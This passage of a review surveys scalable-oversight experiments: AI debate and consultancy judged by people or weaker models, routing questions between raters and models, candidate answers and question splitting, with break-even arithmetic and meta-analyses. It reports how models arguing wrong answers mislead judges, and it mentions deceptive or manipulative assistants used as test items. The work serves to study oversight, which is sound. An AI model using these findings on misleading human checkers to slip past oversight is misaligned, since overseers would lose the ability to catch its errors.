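In the consultancy sessions, judges relied on an adviser they couldn't check, and their accuracy depended on whether it was arguing for the truth. Based on the session counts Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right 84% of the time after sessions in which GPT-4o argued for the truth, up from 62% before. When it argued for the wrong verdict, their accuracy fell by nearly the same amount, from 61% to 37%. True arguments did have some advantage. Among judges who initially disagreed with GPT-4o, it changed the minds of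 75% of those who were wrong and 51% of those who were right.

By contrast, in Michael and colleagues' hidden-story consultancies with GPT-4, judges usually caught the model when it argued for a wrong answer. GPT-4o is a later model, and the COVID-19 claims were not based on a fixed text that could contradict it, but the two experiments differ too much to show which of these factors mattered.

Judges were misled less often when the AI had an opponent. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering "50% sure" every time would score 0.25,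 so judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

Most participants had lived through the pandemic, and the claims were not graduate-level questions. Judges were right 63% of the time before any help, well above chance. Their 7-point gain is therefore better evidence that debate helps people judge contested facts they partly know than that it helps them in a field they know nothing about.

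### Weaker models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with a language model weaker than the debaters. This makes it easier to vary the questions, the procedure and the gap in ability between judge and debaters, but the results may not hold for human judges.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a much larger scale than any human study, with nine sets of questions and about five million model responses. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every question had two options, the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one.

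On some question sets, only the debaters had a source article, as in the QuALITY experiments. On the others, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and college exams, the debaters and judge saw the same material, but the debaters were better at the task. GPQA was used both ways, once with an article, given only to the debaters, that explained the answer, and once without one.

When the debaters could read an article that the judges could not, judges were more accurate with a debate than without help, but no more accurate than when they could read the article themselves. Without an article, the results were mixed, and judges who were weaker than the debaters, but not too weak, gained a little from debate or nothing. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every set of questions, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant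 argues for the wrong answer half the time. Adding rounds or choosing among several drafts of each argument changed the results little.

In another version of consultancy, the adviser chose its own side, as a chatbot normally does. Judges were as easily convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing that it had chosen wrongly, and slightly worse at accepting a correct choice. This finding is more useful than the result that debate beat consultancy, since a developer worried about a model's honest mistakes would want that tradeoff.

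*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. The study used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids. One model, the proposer, proposed a solution to each task. A second copy of that model, the critic, stated whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's side.

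They tested five pairs of debater and judge. The critic helped in three of them, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two it made no difference. The pairs in which it helped had two features in common:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It wasn't enough that the debater was better at solving the tasks, because this was true of all five pairs.
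- The judge checked what the critic said by working through the problem. In the two pairs without a gain, judges tended to summarise the two sides as if they were witnesses. One of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution in at least 67% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in at most 31% when there was one.

The experiment included only five pairs, and since both features were absent in the same two, it can't show which one matters. Elasky and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis. They also found that nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message, and that later rebuttals did not improve accuracy.

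The second feature should worry anyone who hopes to use debate with non-experts. A judge can test a critic's objection to a program by tracing the code on the input that supposedly breaks it. But someone who has never studied virology can do little with the objection that a protein has a different function, except notice that the debaters disagree. The experiment doesn't cover such cases, because Elasky and colleagues chose tasks whose answers a computer could check.

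### Graduate-level questions

No published experiment seems to have had people judge debates about GPQA questions. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether debate helps non-experts, because GPQA comes with scores for specialists and for skilled people outside the field. The nearest evidence again uses models as judges.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. They put each question to two strong models separately and kept those on which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. This left 620 cases in which the debaters already disagreed, so no one had to assign either of them a false answer. One pair of models was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi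 K2 Thinking, both open models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

In debates, each model defended its own answer for up to five turns. Jiang and colleagues compared this with their own method, disagreement resolution. In each turn, the two models look for the specific point causing their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. The researchers also tested the judge with no help, and with two explanations from models that never saw each other's arguments.

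| Help for the judge | GPQA | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| Two separate explanations | 56% | 59% | 55% | 57% |
| Debate | 57% | 52% | 38% | 49% |
| Disagreement resolution | 71% | 66% | 49% | 62% |
| No judge, better of the two models alone | 63% | 69% | 62% | 65% |

(Each figure averages the results for two pairs of debaters and two judges.)

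Judges were right 20% of the time without a debate and 49% of the time with one. However, each debate presented exactly two answers, one of which was right, so picking between them at random would have scored 50%. On average, then, the debates narrowed the choice to two answers but did not help judges tell which was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges did worse than random choice. In 8 of the 12 combinations of judge, debaters and questions, judges did better with two separate explanations than with a debate, which suggests that the exchange itself often lowered their accuracy.

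Disagreement resolution did much better than debate, but it hardly tests the judge. The two models ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in Jiang and colleagues' count the judge then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62% therefore measures how often the two models agree on the right answer. On GPQA they did this more often than the stronger model was right alone, but a person who ignored the discussion and copied its conclusion would have had the same benefit. The method also assumes that both models aim for the correct answer, as Jiang and colleagues state. Two models that shared a false belief or were deceptive could agree on a wrong answer.

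The weakest judges gained most from disagreement resolution, while better judges scored about 3 points higher with debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that capable judges can learn from opposing arguments that weak judges can't follow. Non-experts facing GPQA questions may resemble the weak judges in this respect, but nobody has tested this.

### Where people and models judge differently

Carro and colleagues showed the same kind of debates to people and to models. People's accuracy rose by 16 points, but the models' results were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4, asked without any induced belief, fell from 85% to 79%, which just missed statistical significance, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Three other commercial models barely changed, and three small open models all got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72% to 48%.

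Most of this probably reflects what the judges knew beforehand. The facts were almost certainly in the commercial models' training data, so the debate could add little and might confuse them. People often started with a false belief, and learning a new fact, such as that the Concorde had paying passengers in 1976, settled the question. Debate may help most when it supplies a fact that the judge lacks, which would also explain why it works so well when the debate is about a story the judge cannot read. People judging an unfamiliar technical subject also lack some of the relevant facts.

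To make the models more like people, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold the false general belief, but the models still didn't consistently respond to debate as people did. After a debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people with a false belief, but fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose, as people's did, from 4% to 20%. The instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept its wrong answer may just have been following the first part.

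The COVID-19 experiment was more favourable to using AI models as stand-ins for human judges, at least on average. GPT-4o judged the debates correctly 69.8% of the time without any special instructions, and people did so 70.1% of the time. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's age, politics, education and views on the pandemic, its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%, higher than that of the people it was imitating.

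The uninstructed GPT-4o almost exactly matched the participants' average accuracy, but it reached the same verdict as the human judge in only 68% of the debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Researchers could therefore have used GPT-4o to estimate the participants' average accuracy, but it would have been much less reliable as a way to predict their individual verdicts.

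## Assistance designed to expose the model's errors

A debate needs a second model to look for the first one's mistakes. Researchers have also tried using a single model, by showing people where it is unsure or by giving them only the questions it is likely to get wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from three related studies. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check facts. Xu and colleagues used a mix of questions, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used AI safety tasks, such as judging whether an AI system is lying. Rishub Jain, a lead author of the first study, also directed the other two. The help worked best in the first study, where the task was easiest for a non-expert to check.

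### How the three designs work

In the first design, the model gives its two or three most likely answers with a short reason for each, and the person then answers the question. Unlike a single answer, the list shows where the model is unsure and which alternatives it considered. A bad reason may also be easier to spot beside a better one.

In the second, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each and rates its confidence in each answer. The interface prompts the person to answer the low-confidence parts, and the person may also change the other answers. The model then combines the parts into a final answer. Someone who can't answer a question about a Scarlatti sonata may still be able to look up one fact that the answer depends on. When the model writes the final answer, the score is not strictly a measure of assisted accuracy.

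In the third design, routing, people and the model answer the question separately, and a rule decides which answer to use. The simplest rule uses the model's answer if its confidence is above some threshold and otherwise uses the people's answer, usually a majority vote. Researchers measure confidence by asking the model for a number or by checking how often its answers agree across repeated attempts.

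Like an assisted person, a routing rule is more accurate than the model alone only if it corrects more of the model's errors than it introduces. Perfect routing would choose the right answer whenever either the person or the model had it. No real rule can do this, since that would require knowing the answers in advance, but it gives an upper limit on the accuracy of routing.

### Routing when people can check the facts

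Jain and colleagues asked people on Prolific whether each of 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's replies to real users was accurate. Their model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that gave the same verdict. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers.

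The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences, about 15% of the set, raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain (p = .012).

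Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that worked best on the same sentences they used to score the result. The gain on new sentences would therefore probably be a little smaller.

### Routing on graduate-level questions

Xu and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1,500 questions for a 90% chance of detecting a similar gain. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, then dropped one source because GPT-5-mini got 98% of its questions right. They used 40% of the rest to set thresholds, which left 952 for scoring.

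| | Questions | Unaided, majority vote | Model alone | Best routing | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight sets | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |

Routing corrected a net four answers out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had 5.4% power to detect a gain that small. A test with the usual 5% threshold finds an effect 5% of the time when none exists, so the study could hardly distinguish a gain of this size from no gain. The 69.3% is also the best score among the three routing rules they tried on these questions, which makes routing look slightly better than it is.

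The paper gives no power estimate for the individual question sets. Routing added one correct answer out of 88 on GPQA Diamond and none on Humanity's Last Exam. For a gain on 88 questions to be significant in a standard paired test, routing would have to correct at least six answers without making any correct answer wrong, a gain of nearly 7 percentage points.

The main problem was identifying which questions to send to people. On 85 of the 952 questions, the raters' vote was right and the model was wrong, but the rule sent only 9 of those to people. The model's confidence, adjusted to match its actual accuracy, averaged 65% on those 85 questions, 77% on the questions that only the model got right, and 52% on the 211 that neither got right. The questions where the model was least sure therefore tended to be ones that people couldn't answer either. Even a confidence threshold chosen using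 the correct answers would have reached only 69.5% accuracy.

The raters were "unaided" only in a loose sense, because the 420 people in the final sample could use the internet and even other AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI exclusively. Xu and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, included attention checks and reviewed submissions by hand, but they don't report checking whether anyone had used an AI tool. They recruited from a Prolific pool of people with experience in evaluating models, who would have known how to use one. AI tools may therefore have raised the raters' 44.3% score on GPQA Diamond. On the other hand, participants spent only about three minutes on each question, while the skilled non-experts in the original GPQA study spent more than 30.

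Another flaw in the GPQA questions was that the correct answer was always the first option. Participants chose the first option 38.2% of the time on GPQA and 20.9% on other multiple-choice sets, and Xu and colleagues treat the difference as evidence of a bias towards the first position. But because the first option was always correct on GPQA, 38.2% was also the participants' accuracy, so the comparison can't separate bias from knowledge. Few participants probably noticed the pattern, since they answered little more than one GPQA question each on average.

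### Routing on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues ran a larger test on questions where people and the model were more evenly matched. Their 3,957 questions come from eight sets, none of which consists of graduate-level science questions. Raters judged, for example, whether a plan for a household robot was unsafe, whether a model was lying, and which of two replies in an emotional conversation a user had preferred. In total, 416 raters made 35,613 judgments, or nine per question. Three of the nine came from unaided raters, and three came from raters with each of two kinds of help.

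The vote of three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The vote was right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect method of choosing between the two would have reached 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tested real routing on 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, method of adjusting confidence, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination they used the rule that did best on the test questions, which favours routing, but routing still scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of people alone or the model alone. This comparison is demanding, because someone starting a new task may not know whether people or the model will do better.

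The models' stated confidence was again a weak guide to whether their answers were right. Sonnet's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time. The figure for Google's Gemini was 68%, and chance would give 50%. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence did no better than chance on three sets about detecting deceptive AI assistants.

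A router could also use the content of a question. Xu and colleagues noticed that people and the model made different kinds of mistakes. In one set of search questions, the 12 that only people got right each needed a single look-up, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. In a set about manipulative assistants, people caught social tricks, such as an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical ones, such as suspicious links.

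Shi and colleagues turned these observations into written rules and had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each question and decide whether people or the model should answer it. Averaged over the eight sets, this method scored about 1 point below the model alone, a difference well within chance. The patterns from one collection of questions didn't carry over to another.

### What perfect routing overstates

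Perfect routing would gain about 13 points over Sonnet alone, which Shi and colleagues describe as a large opportunity. But that gain includes people's lucky guesses as well as answers they knew. On a question with two options, a coin flip is right half the time when the model is wrong. If every question in the study had two options, perfect routing between Sonnet and a coin flip would score about 83%, more than the 78.0% for perfect routing between Sonnet and people. Several of the question sets do offer only two answers, but others have many possible answers and are much harder to guess.

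The same correction matters for GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5-mini got 28 of the 88 questions wrong. Blind guessing would get about 7 of those 28 right, and Xu and colleagues' raters got 9 right by vote. So nearly all of the 10-point gap between the model and perfect routing could be luck, which no router could exploit.

On test questions, perfect routing between people and either Sonnet or Gemini would score 78% to 79%, while perfect routing between the two models would score 75%. Shi and colleagues conclude that people add more independent information than a second model does. The models tended to fail on the same questions, but guessing may also help explain the result, because random guesses would be independent of a model's errors.

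### Two candidate answers

Xu and colleagues tested the other two designs on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth of each set, or the bottom fifth for one set. After setting aside some questions for thresholds, they had 122 left. They recruited 46 people to answer questions while seeing two candidate answers, and kept 59 people in the group that answered parts of questions.

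| Least-confident questions | Questions | Unaided | Two candidates | Splitting | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, individual answers | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% | 37.7% |
| All, majority vote | 122 | 35.2% | 38.5% | 29.5% | 37.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, majority vote | 12 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, majority vote | 11 | 0.0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0.0% |

Showing people two candidate answers raised their individual accuracy by 10 points, to just above the model's. When their answers were combined by majority vote, the gain was only 3 points. The majority votes of people shown the candidates were right on one more of the 122 questions than the model was, a difference too small to show that they beat it.

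Most of the gain came from accepting good suggestions. On the 46 questions that the model got right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% (p = .006). On the 76 that it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be due to chance. When the model's own answer was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and 22% of those answers were right. Participants who rejected both suggestions were right 29% of the time.

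Candidate answers helped most when they gave people something to check. In a long story, for instance, readers could use a suggested answer to work out which passage to look for. On tedious tasks, people who might have found the answer by patient work accepted a wrong suggestion instead. Participants also seemed to settle on the first candidate and overlook the second, even when the second was right.

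Xu and colleagues also combined each kind of help with routing, and report that on these 122 questions every combination significantly beat both people alone and the model alone (p < .001). That result is hard to accept because the combinations scored between 38% and 40% on individual answers, barely above the model's 37.7%. In the same analysis, people alone and the model alone barely differ, although their raw scores are 9 points apart. When Xu and colleagues analysed majority votes, none of the differences was significant.

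### Three candidate answers on a larger scale

Shi and colleagues redesigned the candidate answers to reduce over-reliance. Sonnet proposed up to three answers per question, which the interface showed in random order without Sonnet's confidence. The vote of three raters was right on 61.7% of all 3,957 questions, slightly below the 62.5% for unaided raters.

That small change hides two larger ones. On questions that Sonnet got right, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points. On questions that it got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet was right about twice as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancel:

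0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points.

This drop matters more than the total for anyone who uses people to catch a model's mistakes. Raters who saw the candidates caught only a little over half as many of Sonnet's errors as unaided raters did.

In Xu and colleagues' study, candidates did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, probably because unaided people got only 19% of them right. The study used the questions on which the model was least confident. In the larger study, unaided raters correctly answered 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

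Raters seldom chose the right candidate answer when Sonnet had ranked a wrong one first. Shi and colleagues found that, in these cases, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the right one just 11% of the time on the set about lying models and 16% on the set about emotional conversations. Choosing at random among three candidates would do better. Raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so Sonnet's written reasons probably revealed the ranking or were more convincing for that candidate.

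The effect also depended heavily on the task. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about bias and fairness but fell by 26 points on the search questions. Unaided raters were about 80% accurate on the test portion of the search questions, while Sonnet wrote its candidates without searching the web. Raters who trusted those candidates were therefore relying on a worse source than they would have used unaided.

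The number of questions makes these comparisons look more reliable than they are. Only 11 unaided people judged all 640 robot plans. Shi and colleagues collected the unaided and assisted judgments in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. They also don't know who used the internet, since most of the instructions didn't say whether it was allowed.

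### Splitting a question into parts

In Xu and colleagues' version of splitting, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts and answered them all. People helped with the parts on which the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then wrote the final answer from all the parts.

By majority vote, splitting raised the score by 18 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and lowered it by 41.7 on GPQA Diamond. Both figures come from very few questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose from 0 to 2 right out of 11, which is not statistically significant on a standard paired test (p = 0.5). Those two questions were narrow, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about angles in textile permeability, and splitting gave people something specific to look up. Xu and colleagues call splitting the only condition to score above zero on the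 Humanity's Last Exam questions, but in their own results the condition with two candidate answers also scored 18.2%.

On GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 6 of 12 correct to 1 of 12 when questions were split into parts. Even if splitting spoiled five answers and corrected none, the p-value would be about 0.06. Counted by individual answers, the loss was 19 points. A decline is plausible, though, because the questions required people to combine several kinds of specialist knowledge. In chemistry, for example, a solver might have to interpret a spectrum and work out a molecule's symmetry while planning how to make it. On some questions, GPT-5-mini answered every part with at least 90% confidence and without asking for help, but still got the final answer wrong.

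Splitting a question into parts worked best on questions that chain together several facts. On 20 search questions, it raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 45% to 55%, compared with 30% for the model alone. An ordinary person with a search engine could look up each step separately. On 16 questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, the same as the model's own score. The model had passed almost none of the parts to people, so this result mostly reflects the model answering the question itself.

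The design failed on all 17 questions about detecting deception. In one conversation, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, including weeds and how to keep cats away, and none asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People can only correct the parts they are given, so they can't catch the model's mistake if it leaves out the decisive step.

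Shi and colleagues tried to fix this. Their model, Gemini, first stated the purpose of the task and explained how each part served it. It answered each part several times to measure its confidence, and it could split an unresolved part further. At the end, the rater reviewed the combined answer. The raters' vote was right on 64.5% of the questions, 2 percentage points more than unaided raters.

However, raters again corrected fewer of the model's errors. Their accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The design was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini was seldom uncertain. On the largest set, 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater to answer, so raters were mostly reading a finished answer.

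### Showing the evidence without the verdict

After their first routing test, Jain and colleagues looked for a kind of help that would make people more accurate on the sentences that routing sends to them. They ran ten experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output. The comparisons below use the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. Unaided people are more accurate than the model on these sentences.

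| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No difference | No difference |
| Search results and selected quotations | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% (not significant) |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant difference |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
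| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | No difference | No difference |

(Each entry compares these raters with unaided ones.)

Only the search results with selected quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did best when the model was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Adding the model's confidence score did not fix this, even though the score was fairly accurate and the interface explained what it meant. A bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not reduce the over-reliance.

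The last row of the table shows a simple form of debate, in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Raters who saw both arguments scored 64.9%, the lowest of any group, though not significantly lower than unaided raters. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides. Raters also had twice as much text to read as in any other condition, so many may have ignored it.

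The quotations probably worked because an ordinary reader could judge them. If a web page gives the vitamin C content of strawberries, a rater can compare that number with the model's claim. Judges of debates about hidden stories had the same advantage. Shi and colleagues recommend showing evidence first as a promising starting point, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested it, so its effect on graduate-level questions is unknown.

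### Practice changes which help works

Jain and colleagues combined the quotations with routing. They reopened the experiment to all previous participants to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. With the quotations, the vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Using it for those sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, significantly higher than the 89.3% from routing to unaided raters (p = .001) and above the model's 87.7%.

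The comparison isn't quite fair to the unaided raters, because their votes came from the first experiment, when everyone was new to the task, while many of the people with quotations had practised. In a third wave with the same pool, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first. Routing to their votes reached 90.3%, and quotations made no significant difference on the uncertain sentences. Much of the apparent 2-point gain from quotations may therefore have come from practice.

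Practised raters who saw the model's verdict and confidence along with its evidence were significantly less accurate on the uncertain sentences than raters who had no help (p = .004).

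## Why assisted people often score below the model alone

In most experiments with recent models, people with a model's help scored lower than they would have by copying its answers.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the questions right on its own. People using it correctly answer a share *q₁* of those questions, and a share *q₀* of the questions that the model gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is

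*a* · *q₁* + (1 − *a*) · *q₀*.

They beat the model if this is greater than *a*, which happens when

*q₀* > *a*(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *a*).

Here *q₀* is the share of the model's errors that people correct, and 1 − *q₁* is the share of its right answers that they replace with wrong ones. A one-point rise in 1 − *q₁* lowers their accuracy *a* / (1 − *a*) times as much as a one-point rise in *q₀* raises it, because the model gives that many right answers for every wrong one. That ratio is about 2 for a model that is right 65% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time.

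The table shows what share of the model's errors people must correct just to match it.

| Model's accuracy alone | People keep 90% of its right answers | People keep 95% | People keep 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 19% | 9% | 2% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 95% | impossible | 95% | 19% |

To match a model that is 65% accurate, people who keep 95% of its right answers need to correct only about one in eleven of its errors. To match a model that is 95% accurate, they would have to correct nearly all of its errors. If they keep only 90% of its right answers, they can't match it, because correcting every error would still leave them at 90.5%.

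Correcting an error also takes more than noticing it. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one on a two-option question, but on a four-option question it leaves three options, and a guess among them is right a third of the time. If a model is 80% accurate, people who reject 60% of its wrong answers and guess would correct 20% of its errors, but they would score below the model if they also rejected more than 5% of its right answers. Someone without training in organic chemistry is unlikely to be that selective about answers in the field unless the model supplies something they can check.

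As models improve, the errors that remain are probably the hardest to spot. If so, people correct a smaller share of them, even though they need to correct a larger share to match the model alone.

### What help did to the two rates

When Shi and colleagues showed raters candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, *q₀* fell from 36.7% to 20.6% and *q₁* rose from about 76% to about 84%. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the totals are

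- unaided: 0.653 × 0.762 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 62.5%
- with candidates: 0.653 × 0.835 + 0.347 × 0.206 = 61.7%

To match Sonnet's accuracy without help, the raters would have had to correct 45% of its errors. With the candidates, they kept more of its right answers, so they needed to correct only 31%. But the share they did correct fell by 16 points, slightly more than the share they needed to correct. If they had kept the extra right answers and still corrected 36.7% of the errors, as they did without help, they would have scored about 67%, 2 points above Sonnet.

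Shi and colleagues used Google's Gemini to test splitting questions into parts. Gemini alone was right on about 63.4% of the questions. Raters who reviewed its partial answers kept about 89% of its right answers, so they had to correct 19% of its errors to match its score. They corrected 21.8%, and their vote scored 64.5%, about a point above Gemini, though the difference could be chance. Unaided raters, however, had corrected 36.2% of the same errors.

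On the set of plans for a household robot, unaided raters correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. That fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with splitting. Both kinds of help made raters more accurate on the safe plans, but an organisation that employs reviewers to stop dangerous outputs would not want that improvement if it meant misjudging more unsafe plans.

Routing questions between the model and the raters doesn't undo this loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried a rule that kept the model's answer unless an individual rater was more confident than the model. Assisted raters agreed with the model more often when it was right, but this added little because the rule already chose the model's answer on 60% to 70% of questions. On the questions the model got wrong, the combined answers were still 7.2 points less accurate with candidate-assisted raters than with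 unaided ones. With splitting, the loss was 1.7 points and could be due to chance.

### Under-reliance or over-reliance

Researchers have blamed the shortfall both on people trusting the model too little, which lowers *q₁* in the formula, and on people trusting it too much, which lowers *q₀*. Telling people to trust the model more tends to raise *q₁* but lower *q₀*, so fixing one problem can worsen the other.

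The evidence for under-reliance includes the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, in which participants who deferred more to the models scored higher. This is good evidence that participants would have scored higher by deferring more, but it doesn't show much about how well they judged the models' answers. A person who scores 20% alone and has a model that scores 50% raises their expected score each time they copy an answer instead of using their own, even if they choose which questions to copy by flipping a coin. The participants also decided how much to defer, so those who deferred most may have differed from the others in other ways.

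*q₁* can also be low when people don't reject the model's answers. In most of ChatBench's failed conversations, GPT-4o never gave the participant the right answer, often because the participant had left out part of the question. Trusting the model more would not have helped in those conversations.

The evidence for over-reliance is more direct because it comes from cases the model got wrong. Shi and colleagues found that people did worse on these with the model's help, and Jain and colleagues found the same for fact-checkers who saw the model's verdict. Shi's assisted and unaided ratings came from separate studies, but the drop was large and occurred with two different models.

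The same people can trust the model both too little and too much. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers still got about 16% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong, and they left 79% of its errors uncorrected. They had trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and a general instruction to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would not fix that.

The model's accuracy determines which problem lowers the score more. As the model improves, a point of *q₁* affects the score more and a point of *q₀* affects it less, so the case for always deferring to the model gets stronger if only the score matters. But a person who always defers corrects no errors, which defeats the purpose of having them check.

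### What reviews of many experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Most of the systems weren't language models. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, on measures ranging from accuracy to the quality of written work. The review puts these on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

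People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). This comparison slightly overstates the deficit, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

People working with the AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (*g* = −0.54), but they did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46).

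In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Even if the participants kept all the AI's right answers, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they didn't measure this judgment directly. Skilled people also get more answers right on their own, which could help explain the difference.

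A sandwiching experiment deliberately uses people who are less accurate than the model, which makes it harder for them to outscore it even with its help. Bowman and colleagues' success on MMLU in 2022 is less surprising because their participants scored 57.2% unaided, the same as the model did when it answered directly.

The kind of task mattered too. In decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options as they would in a multiple-choice exam, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In tasks such as writing or making images, they did somewhat better (*g* = 0.19), but the gain was not statistically significant. About 85% of the comparisons involved decisions, and only about 10% involved tasks of the second kind.

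Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. More than 95% of the systems had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Across their four comparisons, the average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far from significant.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because the rest didn't include a score for the AI alone. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better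 results on both measures, but the researchers treat this as an idea to test because they didn't control for other differences between the studies.

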